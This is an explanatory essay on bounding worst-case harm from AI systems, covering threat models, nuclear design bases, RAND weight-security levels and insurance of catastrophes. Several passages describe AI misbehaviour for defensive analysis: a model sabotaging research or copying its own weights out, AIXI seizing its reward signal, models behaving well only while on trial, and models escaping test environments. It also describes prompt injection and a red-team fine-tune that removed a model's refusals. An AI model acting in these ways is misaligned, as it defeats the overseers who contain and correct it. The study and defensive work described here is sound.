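# Security engineering for AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic: bounding worst-case harm

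## Security engineering and failures that cannot be undone

Security engineering is the discipline of building systems that keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. It developed in banks, armed forces and computer networks, and it draws on economics and psychology as well as cryptography and software design. Engineers now apply it to artificial intelligence. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is fast becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Some researchers also fear that one failure of a capable enough AI system could do catastrophic harm, which is damage too large or irreversible to accept even once and correct afterwards. Engineers who take that fear seriously want a bound on the harm, meaning an upper limit on its size or probability that holds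 under stated assumptions.

### Attackers and accidents

Safety engineering, a neighbouring field, deals with unintended harm, such as that caused by a worn valve or a flipped bit in a computer's memory. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained how security differs in his 2001 foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, which also appears in the second edition (2008). A reliable program has to work despite random errors, while a secure one has to work despite an intelligent opponent who keeps trying to make it fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

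*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that a public formula derives from the text, and Bob recalculates it on arrival. If the checksum is 32 bits long, a randomly garbled message has roughly one chance in four billion of matching it. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it on purpose, she can use the same formula to compute a new checksum, and Bob's check will pass every time. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key as well as on the text.

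The one-in-four-billion figure was correct for noise but useless against Eve. The same is true of failure rates in general. A flaw that one input in a billion triggers hardly matters if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker searches for that input and, after finding it, can use it repeatedly.

AI makes safety and security harder to separate. An attacker who hijacks a self-driving car can cause a crash, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. Lin and colleagues count misaligned objectives, where an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend, as a safety problem because no outsider is attacking. But a system that can plan might look for ways around its safeguards while pursuing such an objective. A safeguard that works only against random faults would then fail for the same reason as Alice's checksum.

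In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and to the field's preoccupation with future catastrophes. They argue that these lead researchers to treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal, and they would instead judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits. Their objection is about which problems deserve attention, and it leaves open how to engineer against the rare, extreme ones.

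### The vocabulary of AI systems and attacks

Many of the AI systems that raise these worries contain a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to answer questions and write software. Training also sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a language model with tools and some freedom to use them. It may run programs, read web pages or send email over many steps, with little supervision in between.

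A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and the attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try. Agents tend to have a large attack surface because it includes every web page they read. A hostile author can plant text on a page that the model follows as if it were an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection.

A threat model states what the defender is protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the attacker's part of it as a list of goals, capabilities and knowledge. A company guarding its model weights might assume the attacker is a dishonest employee with a valid password, or a foreign intelligence service. A defence that stops the employee may not stop the service, so calling the weights "secure" means little unless the company specifies the attacker.

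### Why the average misleads

Engineers usually rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the severity of the harm, according to *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building products with machine learning. The result is an average loss. This works very well for a bank that faces card fraud, because fraud happens every day, each case is small, and the bank covers the losses from fees.

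One hypothetical system loses $10,000 every day, or $3.65 million a year. Another almost never loses anything, but each year it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that costs $10 billion, which is everything its owner has. Its average loss is 0.0001 × $10 billion, or $1 million a year. Measured by average loss, the second system is more than three times better than the first.

The owner of the leaky system knows what next year will cost and can spend money to reduce that cost. The owner of the brittle system has a 99.5% chance of seeing no losses in fifty years, and would then naturally conclude that the system is safe. In any given year, that owner loses either nothing or everything, never $1 million. If a thousand owners run such systems independently for fifty years, the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. An insurer can spread the cost of a failure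 over the other owners if it ruins only one of them, but not if it ruins everybody.

Growth can make the problem even harder to see. Suppose each round of a gamble has a 99% chance of adding 10% to a player's fortune and a 1% chance of wiping it out. Each round multiplies the average fortune by 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, so after a hundred rounds the average has grown about 5,000-fold, but 63% of the players have nothing. The average is correct, but it is useless to a society that gets to play only once, because it combines the outcomes of many players.

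It is also fragile, because nobody can measure a chance of one in 10,000 by watching a single system for a few years. If the true figure for the brittle system is one in 1,000, its average loss is $10 million and the ranking reverses. The uncertainty is far wider for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that estimates of AI catastrophe rest on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and that they often vary by orders of magnitude. An average loss calculated from such estimates would vary about as widely.

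Making failures rarer can even make them worse. *Safety* borrows the example of a tank of flammable gas from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas early keeps the pressure from getting that high, so a tank with a valve can be safer even if its walls are thinner. The valve limits how bad a failure can be, which is what matters when even one failure is unacceptable.

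### When patching stops working

Ordinary computer security relies on fixing problems after they are found. Somebody finds a vulnerability, sometimes because an attacker has already used it. The software's maker then writes a patch, a change that fixes the vulnerability, and users install it. Banks refund their customers, and companies restore files from backups. Anderson wrote in 2001 that a security design often takes four or five attempts to get right, and that this was far too many. By 2008 Microsoft had replaced its occasional service packs with monthly patches.

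Repair can also be very slow. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) gives the example of MD5, a once-common method of computing digital fingerprints of files. Its weaknesses were public knowledge in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020. People tolerated the losses because they could withstand them.

Engineers in other fields have learned from failed early designs in much the same way. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. About seventy years later, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle that reportedly lacked proper brakes and ran into a wall, a problem that had not arisen with stationary pumps. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but according to Barak, deaths per kilometre travelled took fifty years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Each crash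 killed people, but the industry survived and could study what had gone wrong.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error is unworkable for some risks. He separates endurable disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which destroy their victims or cripple them irreversibly. An existential risk is a terminal one for humanity as a whole, so people have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened. This is close to true by definition for terminal disasters, but whether a given AI failure would be one is an empirical question.

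*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) defines catastrophes as irreparable errors and points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes there are none. Under that assumption, an algorithm can try every possible behaviour and make up its losses later, but a surgical robot cannot be trained safely that way. The paper proposes an agent that asks a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, so that it need not try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. This depends on the agent recognising that a situation is unfamiliar.

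### Is one failure really enough?

The premise that even one AI failure could be too many combines three separate claims: that the damage would be irreversible, that it would happen faster than people could respond, and that smaller failures would not give enough warning. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights or bring back the dead, but it is much harder to show that a disaster would be irreversible for civilisation as a whole. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the path to such an outcome into an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any realistic means of recovery, and they insist that each step needs its own evidence. People live in many places under different conditions, and some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.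 Proof that AI could cause severe disruption is therefore far from proof that it could cause a collapse with no recovery. Engineers do not need the stronger claim, though, because no one would accept a failure that killed a million people as a way to learn, even though humanity would survive it.

An AI system's speed matters because people have to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it before the damage becomes permanent. An agent that takes one action a second takes 28,800 actions during the eight hours its supervisor sleeps. Barak likewise sees a mismatch between how fast AI systems communicate and decide and how fast institutions adapt. But speed depends on the whole arrangement as well as the machine. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent can't make payments faster than that person can read the requests.

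Irreversible damage can also happen slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe people and institutions handing over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back. People would have years to respond, but no single day would seem to require it.

The claim about warnings is the most disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a dangerously flawed system's faults would show up early, because organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has performed well in less critical work. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of something important.

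The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI to be lethal unless its makers solve the problem in advance, and he holds that they must succeed on the first critical try. The AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he rejects the further idea that nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures before that try. The 2026 episodes in which AI models got out of their test environments were failures that people could learn from.

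How reassuring this is depends on whether the system is faulty or adversarial. A long trial will probably expose a careless system, which is careless in small matters as well as large ones, but it may not expose a system that behaves well because it is on trial. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard it as an engineering problem and note that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals. They may be right, but then the safety of the next step depends on how well people can detect deception, and a clean record alone is little evidence of that.

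The premise that failures cannot be undone is false for most mishaps, which people can notice and repair. It is more plausible for a system that has enough access to do permanent damage in one uninterrupted run and whose good behaviour in tests does not carry over to real use. This is a much smaller class than "AI failures", but waiting to see what happens is the worst way to learn about it. Refusing every trial would also be a mistake, because existing hazards would continue to do harm without something better to reduce them.

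### Detection and resilience

Barak thinks that in truly dangerous settings detection matters more than prevention, even when a failure allows no second attempt. His colleague Butler Lampson used to say that the alarm, not the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. Someone serious about building a weapon of mass destruction will turn to other sources if a language model refuses to help. An attacker also has to get past a refusal only once, but has to escape notice on every query. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of flagging each query, sixty queries give a 95% chance of at least one flag.

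Assuming that the sixty chances of detection are independent is generous, because an attacker who learns what the monitor looks for can lower all of them together. Detection also helps only if someone responds to the alarm in time, so the same inequality about response times applies. Barak still calls prevention essential, and argues for detection as a way to catch attacks in progress and stop people before they cause mass harm, but says little about recovering from attacks.

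Barak also makes the more surprising claim that humanity can survive even a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far beyond human ability. The damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. A country with North Korea's present arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but today North Korea is poor and isolated. Barak concedes that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed. The argument therefore holds only if there are many such systems, most of them on the defenders' side, and if attack does not take vastly fewer resources than defence.

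In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) focus on society instead. They favour a broad portfolio of defences and argue that resilience is its most neglected component and must become central. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier described resilience as acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Examples include early-warning systems, incident-reporting rules and helping defenders adopt AI. Like the valve on Leveson's tank, such measures reduce the severity of a failure, and at best they make an otherwise terminal disaster survivable.

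The description "neglected" is now debatable, at least in terms of funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But turning money into working defences takes time, and the gap in infrastructure that Pendleton and colleagues describe was still open in December 2026.

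Some forms of resilience also conflict with prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend that governments promote the open release of model weights, so that powerful AI is widely available for defence and no single point of failure develops. They grant that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government has reason to welcome such releases if it expects many recoverable attacks, but to forbid them if it fears a single unrecoverable failure. Governments that differ on this would have to settle which failure they are preparing for before they could agree on a defence.

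## Choosing the worst case to design for

No design survives everything, so an engineer who promises to limit the worst case has to say which worst case they mean. The worst imaginable outcome is the most harmful one anyone can think of, even if nobody believes it could happen. The worst credible outcome is the most harmful one that informed people consider likely enough to prepare for. The worst outcome within a threat model is the most harm that a specified attacker could do to a specified system, whether or not anyone expects such an attacker.

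Suppose a bank lets a language model answer questions from 10,000 customers and issue each of them one refund of up to $200. Someone could imagine the model starting a panic that ruins the economy. The bank's fraud team might think the worst credible case is a gang collecting a few hundred refunds before anyone notices. If the threat model assumes the attacker has only the chat window, the worst case is a refund to every customer, or 10,000 × $200 = $2 million. If the attacker might also have a staff password that removes the cap, the worst case is losing everything in the refund account. The $2 million figure requires no estimate of likelihood, which is a great advantage when there is no record of past attacks, but it holds only if the attacker doesn't have the password.

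### The nuclear design basis

Nuclear engineers made choosing the worst case a formal step. A plant's design basis is the set of accidents and attacks it must withstand. Under US rules, a design basis accident is one the plant must survive without losing the equipment that protects the public. The classic example is a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. The owner must show by calculation that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if one piece of safety equipment failed at the same time.

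Nuclear engineers chose the largest pipe break as the case to design for, whether or not they expected it to happen. They assumed that a plant that could handle that break could handle any smaller one. That assumption failed at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a valve stuck open and caused a small leak. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted.

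A design basis threat is the equivalent for attackers. The US version describes well-trained, armed people who may have explosives, vehicles, computer skills and help from an employee. Regulators keep the details secret, because an attacker who knew the guards were ready for six people could bring seven. The rules also set an upper limit by not requiring plants to defend themselves against an enemy state, since that is the government's job.

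Fukushima Daiichi shows what can happen when an event exceeds the design basis. The plant's designers planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from a 1960 earthquake in Chile had reached at a nearby port. The owner, TEPCO, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami that reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level flooded the site, where the ground stood at 10 metres. Twelve of the thirteen generators stopped working, the operators could no longer cool the fuel, and three reactors melted down.

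In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible at Fukushima Daiichi. Managers doubted the estimate and asked for more study. The 2011 tsunami was therefore imaginable, and arguably credible, but it was outside the design basis because a design basis also reflects what people have decided to pay for. The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake's centre, stood almost 15 metres above the sea and shut down safely.

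The low figure was one of two problems. The other was that the water, once inside the buildings, disabled the main power equipment and the backups together, a common-cause failure that left very little to limit the damage. US regulators responded by ordering plants to keep portable pumps and generators for events worse than the design basis. Anyone choosing a worst case for an AI system likewise has to decide how strong an attacker to assume and what will still limit the harm if the real attacker is stronger.

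### Five levels of attacker

The closest thing to a public design basis threat for AI is a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. They estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

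| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, a programme against insider threats |
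| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much a state cares about the target. Each year, leading states can run more than 100 operations of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but they mount only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, but says only that someone could "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

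RAND's feasibility estimates are for a single operation. If an operation has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. RAND also suspects that its estimates are too low, because most attacks by well-funded states never become public. It assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. Defense is much harder for a company whose own government is willing to use force against it.

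The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a company can't secure them without cutting that number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore educated guesses about what would work, because no such system has a record of withstanding attacks.

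### Why stolen weights stay stolen

Much of what a developer spends on a model is concentrated in its weights. RAND cites computing costs of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which may be possible to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

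A developer cannot revoke a stolen model. Its monitoring, refusals and account suspensions all depend on users reaching the model through its own servers. A thief can run the model without these safeguards and pass on copies that no later patch will reach. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that have already leaked irreversibly. Neither leak caused a known catastrophe, because those models could not do that much damage. Theft is irreversible for any model, but how much harm follows depends on what the model can do.

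Guarding the weights still leaves other ways to copy a model's abilities. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's model, copying some of its abilities without access to the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Know-how is even harder to protect. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. A developer could meet SL5 for its weights and still be unable to stop others from building a similar model.

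### The highest level in 2026

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies, data centres and government, wants to make it available by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on an attack. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that nobody can add at short notice. A company that prepares now should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

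The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. If the links cannot, companies may have to give up training a model across several sites.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sounds more optimistic, concluding that builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technology. The two positions are compatible because RAND's facilities only run trained models. They have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so researchers who change their code every day could hardly work in them. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

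Practice is well behind either plan. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. An account of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), cites two people familiar with the matter as rating both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below SL3. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. These ratings are informal, but together they suggest slow progress. Standards are also unfinished. At a July 2026 workshop hosted by the US standards agency, speakers were still presenting proposals for SL3 and SL5 (NIST, 2026).

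A developer at SL3 should plan as if a determined state could take its weights. It could try to reach SL5, or it could wait until it has reached SL5 before creating a model whose theft would be catastrophic. A third option, which the nuclear industry uses, is to leave defending against enemy states to the government. Some experts want that for AI too. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank possible projects, and a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, though those companies could not sell deterrence.

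### Does the AI system belong in the threat model?

RAND's five classes of attacker are all people. Thiergart and colleagues add the model itself, which might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the building, and treat it as a kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their first draft includes no measures specifically against it.

The overlap is plausible for theft, because a physical limit on how much data can leave a room works the same way whether a spy or a program is sending it. It is less plausible for sabotage. The draft relies on background checks, interviews and restrictions after employment, none of which has an obvious counterpart for a model. It also requires two people to authorise critical operations, on the assumption that two people are unlikely to share the same bad motive, but two copies of one model might well share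 one.

The AI system's strength as an attacker also changes. A company's next model may be much better at finding vulnerabilities than its current one, whereas the company can assume that a criminal gang will have roughly the same skills next year. A threat model that includes the AI system therefore needs revising for every new model, preferably before the company starts using it.

Designers can include the AI system in the worst case without believing that it is hostile, just as a bank can have two clerks count the cash without thinking they are thieves. The main objection is that every control slows down researchers who are competing with other companies. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' exercise seem to have taken a middle position. In their rankings, the study of AI systems that attack the computers they run on came fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not in the top ten for importance.

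### The security mindset

The argument for treating AI as a possible opponent is older than today's models. Schneier describes the security mindset as thinking about how things "can be made to fail", whereas ordinary engineers think about how to make them work. His example is SmartWater, a liquid carrying a code unique to its buyer, who is supposed to paint it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

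*AI safety mindset*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped found, applies this habit to AI. Its central example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed to maximise a reward signal. Hutter pictured programmers using the signal to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the signal from the programmers. AIXI would be working exactly as defined if it did this.

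Arbital also explains why security is harder than bridge-building in terms of logic. A bridge engineer needs one design that stays up:

∃ design: the bridge stands.

A security engineer needs one design that defeats every attack within the opponent's reach:

∃ design ∀ attacks: the attack fails.

The second statement is harder to satisfy and harder to check, because a thousand failed attacks do not show that the next one will fail. According to Arbital, a powerful AI system that searches for the best way to achieve its objective would pose the same difficulty. A designer who predicts that such a system will do something harmless is claiming that no other option it could find scores higher on that objective.

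Small oddities matter for the same reason. Companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, and presumably assumed that any replies would fail harmlessly. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company could have avoided this by working out what the replies might contain, or by using only addresses it controlled, which works even if nobody foresees the danger.

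In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from ordinary paranoia, which means adding a defence against each attack that comes to mind. He wants designers to reduce the number of assumptions that safety depends on. This is good advice, but it has no stopping point, and a designer who keeps following it ends up designing for the worst imaginable outcome. A threat model sets a limit by specifying which attacks the design must address.

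The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that these intuitions transfer badly to machine learning. Security engineers expect trouble because intelligent adversaries look for flaws. In his view, researchers face no such adversary when they train a model to have good values, since the training algorithm does not search for ways to defeat them. Experience in other fields may also be a poor guide to how trained models behave. For example, engineers can sometimes average the weights of two versions of a model and get a better one, but averaging two lock designs would make little sense.

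Pope also points to progress on specification gaming, where a system follows the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose. Language models trained on more text tend to draw better conclusions from a few examples. One study found that a model trained on little text relied on superficial cues, while one trained on much more came to prefer real features of grammar. If that pattern holds, researchers may be able to convey what they want without first blocking every loophole.

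Defenders of the security mindset accept that training is not an enemy, but they reply that it searches through an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may be able to plan. On this view, researchers need to think like security engineers while choosing what to reward, because afterwards it may be too late. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI, if someone created one, would be an adversary and call for a security mindset.

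Pope and his critics disagree mainly about how often training produces such a system. Pope expects methods that are already improving to make this avoidable, while his critics think most choices of reward and data will fail to produce an aligned system. Pope's argument is a good reason not to reject a training method just because somebody can imagine it failing. It is a weaker reason to leave the AI system out of the design basis, since the people building the containment usually can't tell in advance which kind of system they will have to contain.

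### Benign and malign failures

Christiano narrows the problem by distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, where it may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but uses its abilities for a goal that nobody intended. Christiano does not think engineers can eliminate benign failures in the worst case, or that they need to. He considers malign failures less likely and possibly avoidable.

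"Benign" describes the kind of failure, not its size. A confused system in charge of a chemical plant could kill thousands of people, and Christiano accepts that benign failures could threaten humanity's existence in a sufficiently dangerous setting. He calls them benign because, unlike malign failures, they do not systematically push the world in a bad direction. Malign failures do so because the system keeps working towards the wrong goal and may work around attempts to correct it.

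The distinction can also be unclear. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches for the plan that best fits its prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but a powerful search may find a plan that fits only because of the error, and the system will pursue that plan with all its skill.

Benign and malign failures imply different worst cases for an engineer setting a design basis. An erratic system does whatever damage its mistakes happen to cause, so its record in use gives some idea of what to expect. In a malign failure, the worst case is everything the system can achieve with the access it has. Christiano's category of benign failures also includes systems hijacked by an outside attacker, who may be skilled and patient. Engineers who limit harm therefore have to take some benign failures as seriously as malign ones, even if researchers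 who work on a model's goals can put those benign failures aside.

### Measuring what an attacker could get from a model

A design basis needs numbers as well as categories. In 2025, OpenAI planned to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. Published weights, like stolen ones, cannot be recalled, so OpenAI had to estimate what the models could do after a hostile expert had altered them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They acted as an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and plenty of computing power. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in which it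 could write and run code.

The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than models whose weights were already public, but it was not a large advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

This is a much better test than asking the unaltered model for something dangerous and recording its refusal. But the team could measure only the attacks that it tried. If A is the set of all attacks within the threat model, S is the smaller set that the team tried, and c(a) is how dangerous the model becomes after attack a, then

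max c(a) over S ≤ max c(a) over A.

The left side is what the researchers measured, and the right side is the worst case. Their result is therefore a lower limit on the worst case. Using it as an estimate requires an argument that no attacker will do much better, and that argument gets weaker with time because training methods improve and the weights stay public.

The comparison with o3 also needs care because OpenAI could monitor how people used o3 and suspend their accounts, but it can do neither with a model running on somebody else's computer. Two equally capable models can therefore have different worst cases. Comparing the new model with models whose weights are already public avoids this problem, but shows only how much danger the release adds to what already exists.

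### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Wallace and colleagues measured what a model could do and left open what the resulting disaster would cost. Insurers estimate costs for a living, usually from past claims, and AI has no past catastrophes to supply them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with a standard insurance model of total losses up to time t:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

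N(t) is the number of disasters by time t, and each Z is the cost of one disaster. If disasters happen once every 50 years on average and cost $100 billion each, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. To use the formula, an insurer has to know how large Z might be, which requires some idea of what could go wrong.

The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Estimates based only on the first group are subject to what it calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to judge future risks by past ones. The 3.1-metre wave that Fukushima was originally designed to withstand is an example. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurers estimate their likelihood and cost.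 Each round adds some previously unimagined disasters to the second group, though nobody can know how many remain unimagined.

The US government already does part of this for terrorism. Congress created a terrorism insurance programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and each year the Treasury sends insurers a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls for a version for AI. In the Treasury's 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and injury claims, then work out how much they would pay and how much the government would. The total for one modelled attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion.

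Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of them respond. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. The authors argue that a detailed story prompts people to think of countermeasures even if the loss estimates are poor. They admit that an AI disaster might be global and set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb at a known address.

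*Dark Speculation* also predicts that insurers' discipline will reduce exaggerated fears of AI. The terrorism exercise gives limited support for this, because it estimates what an attack would cost if it happened. Insurers can make a sound estimate of that kind even for an absurd scenario. To screen out implausible disasters, insurers would also have to estimate likelihoods, as the paper proposes, and they have much less evidence for those estimates.

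Others would improve the data or bring in investors. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system, and notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* favours catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. AI developers would pay more interest if independent assessors judged their safety practices poor, giving them a reason to improve before anything went wrong.

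A database can record only disasters that have happened, so it would help most with smaller, more frequent ones. Bonds and insurance can cover larger losses, but not one that ruins everyone who would have to pay. A developer that included such a disaster in its design basis would have to prevent it by other means.

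## What it means to bound harm

Engineers who can't insure against a disaster have to limit the harm itself, and there are three quantities they can cap. A cap on size means that the harm never exceeds a fixed amount. A cap on probability means that harm above some amount is rare. A cap on expected harm limits the average over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its likelihood. If X is the amount of harm, the caps are:

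- size: X ≤ L
- probability: P(X ≥ h) ≤ p
- expected harm: E[X] ≤ c

### A trading agent with $10,000

Suppose an investor lets an AI agent trade shares with an account containing $10,000. The agent can't borrow money or sell shares it doesn't own. However badly it trades, the investor can't lose more than $10,000. Capping the size of the loss this way requires no estimate of how likely the agent is to fail.

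The investor's broker might instead offer a 1% cap on the chance of losing $2,000 or more in a year, or a $300 cap on the expected loss. A cap on expected loss also caps the probability of a large loss. If the expected loss is at most $300, counting any profit as a loss of zero, then the chance of losing at least $2,000 can't be more than 300/2,000, or 15%, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected loss above $300. But a cap on probability doesn't cap the expected loss unless something also limits the size of the loss. If the agent could borrow, the 1% case might be a loss of $5 million, which would add $50,000 to the expected loss.

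Capping the average can leave many bad outcomes. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared ways of training agents in simulated environments with a cost limit of 15 per run. One common method controls only the average cost, and at least a tenth of its runs went well over 15. Other methods controlled the 90% quantile, the level that nine runs in ten stay below, and kept it within the limit. Even those methods allow one run in ten to exceed the limit by any amount.

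Engineers can divide a cap on the probability of harm among its possible causes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for an AI agent at a company called RobotCorp. It caps the chance of harm without human malice at 1 in 20,000 and allots half to mistakes and half to scheming, in which the agent deliberately works against its operators. The sum of the two halves is a valid cap on the total even if the causes are related, but only if the list of causes is complete. The cap also needs a time period, because a 1 in 20,000 chance every day comes to almost 2% a year.

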